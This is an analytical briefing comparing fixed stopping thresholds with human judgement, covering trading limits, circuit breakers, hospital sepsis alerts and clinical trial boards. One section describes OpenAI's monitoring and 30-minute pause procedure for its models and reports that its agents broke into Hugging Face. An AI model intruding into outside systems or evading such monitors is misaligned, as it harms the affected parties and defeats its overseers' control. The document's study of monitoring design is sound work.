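ESMA began the review behind this briefing after share prices in the Nordic countries plunged on May 2, 2022. A Citigroup trader in London had meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the bank had no hard limit that would have rejected the whole basket. The trader received a pop-up with 711 warnings but could dismiss it without scrolling through them. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell the shares over the day, which had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

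A soft limit is useful only if the trader considers each warning, so ESMA recommends that dismissing one take some effort, such as entering the order's details again. Repeated warnings should alert the staff who monitor trading. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, commends firms that make traders record why they released an order and have a supervisor check the reasons later. This leaves the decision to the trader but keeps a record of how well that judgement worked, like the record of exceptions in the hiring study.

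Supervisors have found that many firms set their limits badly. FINRA criticises firms whose limits were unreasonable for their business or who could not show how they had chosen them. Some firms raised a limit during the day without approval or a written reason, and had no way to ensure that it later returned to its old value. A temporary increase that nobody reverses becomes the new limit, much as each accepted O-ring problem became part of NASA's standard. Other firms exempted some types of order from their price controls, a gap similar to Knight's, or let an exchange set their thresholds. FINRA does not report how many firms had each fault.

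ESMA found that most European firms had built limits into their trading, but that their practices often differed and were not always robust. It now expects firms to base their levels on quantitative data, document the reasons and count how often each limit triggers. It also says that firms must apply the limits to the original order as well as to the smaller orders it is split into, and that an algorithm's running total must not exceed the original amount. The check on the running total is meant to catch software stuck in a loop, and would have caught the fault at Knight Capital.

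The British findings are more favourable. Most of the ten firms whose limits the FCA found adequate in 2025 had adjusted them to the type of algorithm and asset. Many ran the checks on an internal server, which stopped orders over the limit from leaving the firm. However, some compliance staff did not understand well how the controls worked, and the FCA required two firms to attest to their progress on shortcomings (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025). The ten were specialist trading firms, so their results may not apply to banks and brokers whose staff also enter orders by hand.

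### Market-wide circuit breakers

A firm's limit affects only that firm's business, but a market-wide circuit breaker also stops people whose systems are working well, so a false stop does much more damage. The American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, and have since changed the trigger levels several times.

The circuit breaker had triggered only once before 2020, on October 27, 1997, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. The exchanges had defined its levels in points of the Dow Jones index, and share prices had risen so far that the first level, a 350-point fall, amounted to only 4.5 per cent. Trading stopped for half an hour. Less than half an hour after it resumed, the index reached the second level, a fall of 550 points or 7.1 per cent, and the market closed early. The Dow regained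 4.7 per cent the next day, which suggests that the closure was unnecessary.

The exchanges then raised the levels to 10, 20 and 30 per cent. On May 6, 2010, the Dow fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within minutes, without triggering a halt. *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* (2020), by the American stock exchange IEX, reports a consensus that a halt would have been better. In 2012 the exchanges lowered the levels and replaced the Dow with the S&P 500, a broader index.

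The present levels are falls in the S&P 500 of 7, 13 and 20 per cent from the previous day's close. At 7 or 13 per cent, trading stops for 15 minutes, unless the fall comes at or after 3:25 p.m., and each of these halts can happen only once a day. At 20 per cent, the market closes for the day. During the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, the index reached the 7 per cent level four times. The table follows the timeline in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

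| Date in March 2020 | Time of the halt | After trading resumed | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34 a.m. | Recovered to 5.5% down, then fell | 7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35 a.m. | Recovered a little, then fell | 9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30 a.m., one second after the opening | Resumed lower, recovered, fell again late in the day | 12% |
| 18 | 12:56 p.m. | Fell further, then rallied | 5.2% |

The working group concluded that the breaker had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The group consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so its members were assessing a rule they had written or traded under. On three of the four days the index closed below the level at which trading had halted, but closing prices alone can't show whether the halts calmed the market, because nobody can observe how far the index would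 have fallen without them.

The episode exposed a mismatch between the futures and stock markets. Futures contracts on the S&P 500 trade overnight, and at the time they could not fall by more than 5 per cent. They hit that limit before three of the four halts, so investors could not see how much further they would have fallen. The futures exchange later widened its overnight limit to 7 per cent. It also began reopening futures five minutes before shares resumed trading after a halt, so that traders would have a price to go by.

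While preparing for a test in 2019, the exchanges also discovered that they planned to reopen in different ways on the morning after a 20 per cent fall. They agreed to use their normal opening procedures, and changed their rules in March 2020.

### China's circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5 per cent move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day.

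On January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell through both levels, reaching the second about seven minutes after the first halt ended. On January 7 it fell through both again, and the market closed within half an hour of opening, including the 15-minute halt. That evening the China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule, judging that its harm outweighed its benefits. The commission said the rule had produced a magnet effect, in which investors traded early because a halt was near.

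Investors had other reasons to sell. The yuan was weakening, manufacturing figures were poor, and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire. Share prices kept falling after the regulator removed the breaker. Shanghai's main index lost 5.3 per cent on January 11 and 6.4 per cent on January 26. The breaker cannot have caused those falls, so it may not have caused all of the earlier ones. How quickly the index's loss grew from 5 to 7 per cent is better evidence against the rule than the size of the falls.

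The levels were also close to the market's normal daily movements. Chinese shares had fallen by more than 5 per cent in a day several times during the crash of summer 2015, so a 5 per cent threshold was likely to cause frequent halts.

### The magnet effect

The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the basic theory in 1994. If traders fear that a halt will shut them out, they trade earlier. Their selling pushes the price towards the level that triggers the halt, which makes the halt more likely.

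Suppose a fund must raise cash today. If it waits until the afternoon, it expects to sell for half a per cent more. But if the market closes first, it will have to borrow, at a cost equal to 3 per cent of the sale. Waiting is worthwhile only while the chance of a closure is below one in seven. A second investor needs cash less urgently and would lose only 1 per cent if the market closed, so she can wait until the chance reaches one in three.

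A closure becomes more likely as the market nears the level that triggers it. If a price moves at random, it is about twice as likely to touch a level before the end of the day as to finish the day beyond it. Under China's rule, trading resumed with the index down about 5 per cent, two percentage points from closure. If the market's movement over the rest of the day had a standard deviation of two points, the chance of closure was about 32 per cent. The fund would sell at once. If its sales pushed the index down by another tenth of a point, the chance would rise to 34 per cent, and the second investor would sell too.

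Under the American rule, trading resumes at about 7 per cent down, and the chance of falling the six points to the next halt is about 0.3 per cent. That halt would last 15 minutes, and the market would have to fall another seven points to close for the day, so both investors would wait. In a more volatile market, with a standard deviation of three points, the chance of reaching the next level would be about 50 per cent in China and 5 per cent in the United States. The wider gap makes a second halt less likely even if nobody reacts to the prospect of one, and it also gives people less reason to react.

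Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues (2024) reach a similar result in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* without assuming that anyone needs cash. Their model has two groups of investors, one more optimistic about shares than the other. The optimists borrow to buy more shares. While the market is open, they can manage the risk by selling as prices fall, but they cannot sell once it closes. So as a closure approaches, they have to repay their loans by selling to the pessimists, who will buy only at a lower price. The circuit breaker lowers share prices, makes them more volatile and increases the probability that they reach the level that triggers a halt. The effect is stronger when the pessimists hold little of the wealth, because prices then start close to what the optimists think the shares are worth and have further to fall.

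Their model leaves out the problems that a circuit breaker is supposed to solve. Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein made the opposite case in 1991. When many orders arrive at once, buyers cannot tell what price they will pay when their orders go through, so people who would buy at the current price stay away. A pause lets them see the prices on offer and return. Whether a halt helps depends on which group is larger, the buyers who return during the pause or the investors who sell early to avoid it.

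### Evidence on the magnet effect

Studies of actual halts have had mixed results. Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz examined trading on the New York Stock Exchange around the 1997 halt and found signs that traders had brought their trades forward. The first and second thresholds for halting trading that day were only 2.6 percentage points apart, almost as close as China's.

The World Federation of Exchanges found that in March 2020 traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts. Share prices became steadier and more informative after trading resumed. The federation represents exchanges, which run circuit breakers, but its study used detailed records of trades and quotes. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the 7 per cent level. It also quoted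 the New York Stock Exchange's finding that on three of the four days the market then stabilised near that level for most of the day.

A faster fall near the halt level is weak evidence of a magnet effect, because a market that drops 7 per cent in a day is usually falling fast anyway. A better test would compare these falls with equally steep ones that had no halt ahead of them. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* estimated the effects of the halts themselves. Immediately after trading resumed, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen furthest. The study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market, which fits Greenwald and Stein's account of buyers returning.

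March 2020 was a poor test of the magnet effect. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, and on March 16 traders had one second to react. The index approached the level gradually only on March 18, over about two hours. The halts also lasted just 15 minutes, so being caught in one did a seller little harm. In Chen and colleagues' model, the market stays closed until the end of the day, as it did at China's second level. The calm before the American halts is therefore compatible with their theory, and is weak evidence of how traders would behave as the index approached a 20 per cent fall.

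Traders can react in this way only because they know the level and can act before the market reaches it. Knight's router could not have sped up its orders to beat a limit, so the magnet effect is less of a risk for a firm that sets limits on its own software. Exchanges could remove the known level by leaving halts to an official's judgement, but investors who suspected a closure was coming might then sell early at any point in the fall. The American exchanges have kept published levels and put them far apart. After March 2020 the working group considered lowering the first level from 7 to 5 per cent to match the futures market, but rejected the idea because of the industry's earlier experience with levels that were too low.

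## Why fixed levels misfire

China's circuit breaker failed partly because its two levels were so close together, and it might have worked with a wider gap. The case for judgement rests on failures that can occur even when an organisation has chosen its levels carefully.

### Cases nobody foresaw

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as an entrenched generalisation, which people follow even when it does not serve its purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen exists to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. It is over-inclusive because it also bars some careful fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it admits some reckless adults. Even a rule that fits every known case may fit badly in a situation its author could not have imagined.

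A fixed level can misfire when the seriousness of errors varies. A rule might halt a system when the weekly audit finds 34 or more errors. One week the audit finds 40, but 30 of them are misprinted postcodes that did no harm. Another week it finds only ten, all of them refusals of emergency payments. The rule halts the system in the first week and leaves it running in the second, because whoever chose 34 assumed that errors would be about as serious as usual.

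A manager who treated the level as a rule of thumb could get both weeks right, but then the level would no longer constrain her. Schauer also describes a middle position, in which people decide each case on its merits but also weigh the value of having a rule. The manager would then depart from the level only when the benefit outweighed the damage to its credibility. Schauer regards rules largely as a way of allocating power. A fixed level moves power from the manager on the day to the person who set it, so the choice between a fixed level and judgement at the time depends partly on which of them the organisation trusts more.

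In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a justified exception. A formula predicts with 90 per cent probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because it does not account for broken legs. An engineer who discovers that test records have leaked into this week's audit has a similar reason to ignore a count of 36 errors.

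People too often think a case justifies an exception, as the hiring managers' decisions suggested. Meehl's broken-leg example is persuasive because anyone can verify the injury and it will almost certainly change the person's evening. "These errors look different from the usual ones" is a much weaker reason. An organisation can allow exceptions only on grounds that an outsider could check.

Foreseeing more cases also costs money. *Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), compares rules, which are set in advance, with standards, which are worked out case by case. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and an instruction to drive safely is a standard. Rules typically cost more to create and standards more to apply, so a rule is a better investment the more often people will use it.

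Suppose an organisation spends €60,000 on the data and tests needed to set a critical level, and €200 each time someone checks a reading against it. Without the level, each decision needs a panel meeting that costs €5,000. The level pays for itself after 13 decisions, which takes three months if the question arises weekly but 26 years if it arises once every two years. These figures cover only the cost of deciding, and one bad halt could outweigh them. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to adjust their conduct in advance when they can easily work out how a rule applies to them, as the insurer's supplier did in the earlier example.

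### Measures that drift away from the harm

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. A measure tracks harm only while people behave as they did before, and a stopping rule gives them a reason to change. Suppose a fraud unit must switch off its scoring system when caseworkers clear 40 per cent of flagged claims. With the share at 39 per cent, the head of the unit could ask caseworkers to leave doubtful claims open until next month. This would lower the share but make innocent claimants wait longer.

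Incentives can change what hospitals record. Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, report that differences in payment measurably increased recorded diagnoses of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A hospital that used those records to check a sepsis model would see more sepsis even if its patients had not changed.

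A measure can also drift without anyone trying to influence it. Hospitals judge a prediction by what happens to the patient afterwards, but the prediction changes what doctors do. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes how doctors who act on a warning can prevent the illness and so make a correct warning look like a false alarm. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes a bias in the other direction. The study counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt exactly those orders. A critical level for accuracy could therefore trigger too early because of the first effect or too late because of the second. In the study by Wong and colleagues, recorded sepsis rates stayed about the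 same after a new model replaced the old one, so the change of model probably did not distort the labels much.

Goodhart's law is a reason to protect the measure from manipulation, but only sometimes a reason to replace it with judgement. If an independent team rechecks a random sample of decisions, the system's owner can do little to manipulate the measure. A manager who decides without a fixed level may be relying on the same manipulated reports. Her judgement has an advantage over a fixed level when she can see the harm in some other way, for example by talking to claimants.

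### Alarms that people ignore

A warning level is useful only if people respond to it, and in hospitals they often don't. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, dangerous drug combinations and unusual doses, but doctors can usually dismiss the warnings. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent of alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2 per cent of 38,409 alerts, even though these were classed as very severe.

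People may override alerts partly because they see so many. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers who had triggered more than 20 kidney-related alerts in three years overrode 90.5 per cent of them, compared with an average of 70 per cent among the others. These prescribers may have stopped paying attention, or they may have treated more patients for whom the alert was wrong. Reviewers judged only 29.4 per cent of a sample of 289 overrides to be appropriate.

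Other alerts should be overridden. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that an override may reflect a duplicate message or a sound clinical decision. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 per cent. At the teaching hospital, pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2 per cent of the overrides they reviewed. If most alerts are useless, doctors are right to dismiss most of them, but the habit can lead them to dismiss the occasional important one too.

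Organisations can respond by removing the worst alarms. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports that eleven of 1,500 types of interruptive alert at one American institution accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Grading alarms by severity may also help. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a comparison of two hospitals in which clinicians accepted all of the most severe warnings at the hospital where the software graded them, and 34 per cent at the hospital where it did not. The 100 per cent rate suggests that the graded software may not have let clinicians refuse.

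A doctor may see several alerts in a shift, whereas the audit described earlier would produce a false warning every few months, so staff would probably override warnings from a well-designed stopping rule less often than doctors override these alerts. An automatic halt at the critical level does not depend on anyone's attention, but staff who have sat through several false stops may still press for a higher level or disconnect the switch.

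### Readings just below the level

A critical level splits a gradual risk in two, and people may treat everything below the level as safe. In the audit example, the level is 34, so 33 errors do not trigger a halt. But a sound system would produce 33 or more errors only about once in five years, so that count is strong evidence of a fault. A manager who might well have investigated it without a fixed level can instead report that the system has passed.

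The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have used, creates the same risk with patients. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and hospitals commonly alert staff when the score reaches 5 or 6. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis at a large academic hospital, so a nurse who took the absence of an alert as reassurance would have been wrong about those patients.

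Some evidence suggests that people do relax in this way. Finlayson and colleagues cite a case in which radiologists relied too heavily on software for reading mammograms and became less able to detect disease themselves. It is unclear how far this applies to managers watching a stopping rule.

Several remedies leave the fixed level in place. Staff can report the reading itself instead of "pass" or "fail", recheck some cases that fell below the level, and keep a running total so that a series of near misses triggers a halt. Relying on judgement doesn't guarantee more care with borderline readings either, as NASA's reviews of the O-rings showed.

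### Halts that do harm

The right stopping threshold depends on how much harm a halt would do, which may change after the organisation sets the threshold. Suppose a welfare agency's software calculates and pays 20,000 benefits a week. A fault makes 8 per cent of the payments wrong, and each of those 1,600 errors does €50 of harm, or €80,000 a week. If the agency halts the software and pays everyone by hand a week late, the delay costs each claimant €10, and the halt does €200,000 of harm. If it has enough spare caseworkers to pay everyone within a day, the delay costs each claimant €1, and the halt does €20,000 of harm. An error rate of 8 per cent therefore justifies a halt only when the agency has the spare caseworkers.

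In hospitals, the loss from a halt could include deaths. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that patients' risk of dying was 19 per cent lower with sepsis alerts. This is only an association, because hospitals that introduce alerts may also improve their sepsis care in other ways. Hospitals also come to depend on the software for patient care, which is why Wong and colleagues could not run the old and new sepsis models silently side by side in the 2026 validation. In markets, even the prospect of a halt may do damage, through the magnet effect.

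An organisation can reduce the harm by preparing a fallback and restricting the system before halting it. It can also add a condition to the rule, such as "halt at 8 per cent if caseworkers can pay everyone within two days". Each extra condition makes the rule harder to write and covers only what its author foresaw. After several conditions, it may be easier to ask a competent person whether the fallback is ready.

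### Avoiding the measurement

If a reading can trigger a halt, the people the halt would harm have a reason not to take it. Without falsifying anything, they can postpone the audit or make it smaller. Suppose a manager cuts the weekly audit from 400 decisions to 100 and correctly recalculates the critical level with the same three-deviation formula. The new level is 12 errors, and the weekly chance of catching an 8 per cent error rate falls from 38 to 10 per cent.

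There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that only 58.1 per cent of a national sample of American hospitals monitored their models after deployment in 2024. Many of the rest may have lacked staff or money. Anthropic has made a related complaint about bad incentives around its own ambiguous thresholds.

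People who rely on judgement avoid unwelcome information too. The Robodebt officials left legal advice in draft for more than a year, even though they had no stopping rule to trigger. A rule has the advantage that it can require the measurement as well as the halt. It can fix the date and size of each audit, assign the work to another department and treat a missing reading as if it had crossed the critical level, so that the system's owner gains nothing by avoiding the measurement.

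### Michigan's sepsis alert

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic Sepsis Model alerts, between three and four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient. The model's score is meant to give the percentage chance that a patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours, and the hospital alerted staff when it reached 6. Nurses had reported that alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable", according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

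The hospital's clinical AI committee made the decision. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee, explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A feverish patient was now much more likely to have Covid, and the model was raising spurious alerts.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later measured the rise at Michigan and three other health systems. They used an alert level of 6 everywhere, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and lined up the hospitals by the date of the first Covid case.

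| Days from the first Covid case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 15 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 to 6 days after | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 to 13 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 to 20 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 to 27 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 to 34 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 to 41 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the week starting three weeks before the first case and the week starting three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35 per cent and the number of alerts rose by 43 per cent. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This can explain why a higher share of patients had alerts, but the nurses also had more work because the total number of alerts rose.

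#### A level for alert volume

The hospitals' combined figures show roughly when different levels of alert volume would have triggered a halt. The first two levels below are three standard deviations above the average for the nine weeks ending with the week of the first case. The other two are round percentages that a committee might have chosen. The table assumes that staff check the average at the end of each week.

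| Invented critical level | First reading above it | Day of the halt | Compared with Michigan's halt (days 21 to 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3% of patients with an alert | 10.6% | 14 | One to two weeks sooner |
| 1,039 alerts a day | 1,042 | 21 | Up to a week sooner |
| 25% more alerts than normal (1,151 a day) | 1,363 | 28 | Up to a week later |
| 50% more alerts than normal (1,381 a day) | 1,478 | 35 | One to two weeks later |

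The level for the share of patients would have triggered first, but the share had risen only because other patients had gone home. Nurses were receiving slightly fewer alerts than normal that week. The level of 1,039 alerts would have worked better, though the count passed it by just three. If the calculation leaves out the week of the first Covid case, the level rises to 1,047 and the halt comes a week later. Michigan's own figures may have differed from the combined ones, but a level for alert volume would probably have given Michigan a week or two at most.

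More seriously, an outbreak of bacterial sepsis would increase the number of alerts in the same way, and under such a rule the hospital would then switch off its warnings just when patients most needed them. The committee knew that the new patients had Covid, which a count of alerts does not show.

#### A level for accuracy

A fixed level for accuracy could have triggered a halt to Epic's sepsis model before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, which found a combined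 AUC of 0.65 across several studies.

HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) dates the Michigan data to between December 2018 and October 2019. If the hospital had set a critical level of 0.70 and analysed the data promptly, it would have halted the alerts months before its first Covid patient, but the researchers published their results only in June 2021. The result also depended on how the researchers defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had used billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. A hospital that used Epic's definition might have found nothing wrong.

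Once the pandemic had begun, accuracy would have been slow to reveal a problem. The Michigan data average about 845 hospital stays a week, about 59 of them with sepsis. By a standard formula, the AUC for one week has a standard deviation of about 0.04. A critical level three standard deviations below 0.63 would be 0.51, and the model would fall that low only if it had become almost useless. Pooling four weeks of data would raise the level to about 0.57, but by then the hospital had already acted.

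Covid also blurred what counted as a correct alert, because the virus itself can cause sepsis. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) found such sepsis in 28.2 per cent of Covid-positive stays at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. A correct alert for one of these patients might still have prompted the wrong response, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures around bacterial infection. A rule written in 2019 would have produced a different accuracy figure depending on whether its author had written "sepsis" or "bacterial sepsis", and few authors would have seen why the choice mattered. This is the kind of unimagined case Schauer had in mind.

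#### Was the halt right?

Nobody has shown that the model became less accurate that April. The study of 24 hospitals did not test accuracy, and the extra alerts may have been partly due to sicker patients who did need attention. A comparison of nine hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, gives the committee's view some indirect support. It found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had several illnesses, and the pandemic had pushed hospitals in that direction.

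The nurses' complaint also gave the committee a reason to switch off the alerts regardless of their accuracy, since even correct alerts do little good if staff cannot respond to them. The harm from switching them off was probably modest, given how many cases the model missed, but no study has measured it.

Judgement worked less well before and after the pandemic. The hospital had run a weak model for more than a year before the first Covid case. Finlayson and colleagues wrote that the committee had "decommissioned" it, but the alerts later came back. According to the 2026 validation, Michigan was still using the original model to alert staff until it adopted a new version in November 2024. Its own researchers had published the figure of 0.63 more than three years earlier. The hospital may have reasonably judged that a weak alert was better than none, or it may have been reluctant to give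 up the system.

The committee's timing in April 2020 was about as good as a well-chosen volume threshold would have given, and the committee had better reasons. But an accuracy threshold, with a requirement to measure accuracy, could have exposed the model's weakness much sooner.

### When judgement should beat a fixed level

Judgement is most likely to beat a fixed level when serious trouble is rare, the available measures track the harm poorly, the harm grows slowly, and the people who decide have good information and little stake in continuing. Some of these conditions are better supported than others.

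The case for using judgement in rare events rests mainly on reasoning. Kaplow's comparison of costs supports it, and an organisation has little chance to test a fixed level against rare faults. But people also have no practice at handling faults they have never seen.

Plenty of evidence shows that fixed levels fail when they rely on poor measures. Under Robodebt, the share of people found to owe nothing looked normal while the scheme was raising false debts. In the 2026 validation, the score needed to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases with Epic's newer model ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a level borrowed from another hospital could be badly wrong. This evidence does not show that people do better with the same poor measures, and the Robodebt officials did not. In Michigan, the nurses and the committee did better because they knew something that a simple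 count left out.

People have time to think about slow harm, but they still have to notice it. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. When researchers applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019, it missed one more case of sepsis per 100 patients and raised seven more false alarms. A committee would have had years to discuss this decline, but the change in any one month would have been tiny. The O-ring reviews suggest that people adapt to gradual deterioration, while a running total is designed to detect it. Speed is therefore no reason to prefer a preset threshold when harm is slow, but the slowness doesn't give judgement an advantage either.

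The best experimental evidence, from the study of executives and failing products, supports choosing people with little stake in continuing. The evidence on good information is thinner and comes mainly from Michigan, where the nurses dealt with the alerts every day. No one seems to have directly tested well-informed people with no stake in a system against a fixed level on the same cases, comparing their false stops and missed stops.

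## Stopping rules that leave room for judgement

An organisation can fix some parts of a stopping rule in advance and leave others to people's judgement at the time. OpenAI sets the alarm and the deadline in advance, and its staff judge whether the alarm is genuine. Medical researchers calculate stopping boundaries for a clinical trial, and a committee advises whether to act on them. Some software companies let a program settle the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to an engineer. The US nuclear regulator can excuse a plant from a shutdown that its licence requires. The EU's AI Act requires organisations to suspend a risky system but leaves them to judge how much risk justifies suspending it.

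### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring that the company set up after its agents broke into Hugging Face, when it also paused some training. The procedure has five steps:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text that a model produces at each step.
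2. The detectors pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing something concerning.
4. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. Unless those teams can conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

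The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol uses tools. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that a newer model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it extended the monitoring to all other tool use by Astra. Before these changes, it mainly monitored internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and left some tool-using work unmonitored.

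OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference is running a model, as opposed to training it). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors. If the share were a quarter, the overhead would be 5 per cent of the total.

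Whether an unresolved alarm should lead to a pause depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose pausing a harmless run wastes $50,000 of computer time, and letting a real breach continue does $20 million of damage. Pausing is then better if the chance of a real breach is above about 0.25 per cent, or one in 400. The chance is probably higher than that if three teams have failed to explain the alarm in half an hour. Continuing would be better only if a pause were far more expensive or nearly all unexplained alarms turned out to be harmless.

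The two half-hours can add up to an hour, and Knight Capital lost its $460 million in less time than that. The rule therefore works best when other barriers can contain a misbehaving agent during that time, and OpenAI has also isolated its riskier workloads from the internet. Another weakness is that the research team helps decide whether the alarm is false, although it may have a stake in the run continuing. OpenAI's account doesn't include the number of alerts, pauses or false alarms, so outsiders cannot yet judge how often the rule leads to false or missed stops.

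### Boundaries as advice to a committee

In a large clinical trial, an independent data and safety monitoring board sees the interim results while the doctors and patients do not know who is taking which treatment. The board compares the results with boundaries fixed in advance, but it can recommend stopping before the results reach a boundary or continuing after they cross one. Of two trials in the Women's Health Initiative (WHI), an American government programme, one was halted after its results crossed a boundary and the other was halted although its results had not crossed one.

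Two Women's Health Initiative trials tested whether hormone pills prevent heart disease in women after the menopause. One gave oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo to 16,608 women. The other gave oestrogen alone or a placebo to 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. In *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials*, Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues (2007) describe how statisticians invented sets of interim results and asked members of the monitoring board whether they would stop, continue or be unable to decide. The statisticians then designed stopping boundaries that matched the members' answers. A company could do the same before launching an automated decision system, by asking its managers which combinations of errors and complaints would make them halt it.

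The plan allowed stopping for harm only if the results for at least one disease crossed that disease's boundary and a global index indicated overall harm. The index counted women who had suffered any of the monitored diseases or died of another cause. The board was to review the results every six months, using boundaries that followed the O'Brien–Fleming scheme described earlier. The plan required less evidence for harm than for benefit because the participants were broadly healthy volunteers.

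The table compares each trial's results with its boundaries shortly before the trial stopped. The figures give the difference between the hormone and placebo groups in standard deviations. A negative figure means more disease among the women taking hormones, and a result crosses a boundary by falling below it.

| Measure | Oestrogen plus progestin, February 2002 | Boundary | Oestrogen alone, August 2003 | Boundary |
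|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | −3.19 | −2.32 | 1.87 | −2.03 |
| Stroke | −2.33 | −3.25 | −2.54 | −2.79 |
| Global index | −1.62 | −1.00 | −0.22 | −1.00 |

#### The 2002 halt

The trial of oestrogen plus progestin met both conditions in early April 2002, when statisticians analysed the data collected up to the end of February. The board's next meeting was about eight weeks away, so the statisticians ran an extra analysis with two more months of data to guard against a chance result. The test statistic for breast cancer was still past its boundary, at −2.92. On May 31 the board unanimously recommended stopping, and the director of the government institute that funded the trial accepted the recommendation at the meeting.

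Signs of harm had appeared long before that. By early 2000, women taking the combined pills had more heart disease, strokes and blood clots in the lungs, but no single disease had crossed its boundary. The board had letters about the risks sent to all participants that year and again in 2001, and recommended that the trials continue. Like a warning level, the letters gave the board a way to respond without halting the trials.

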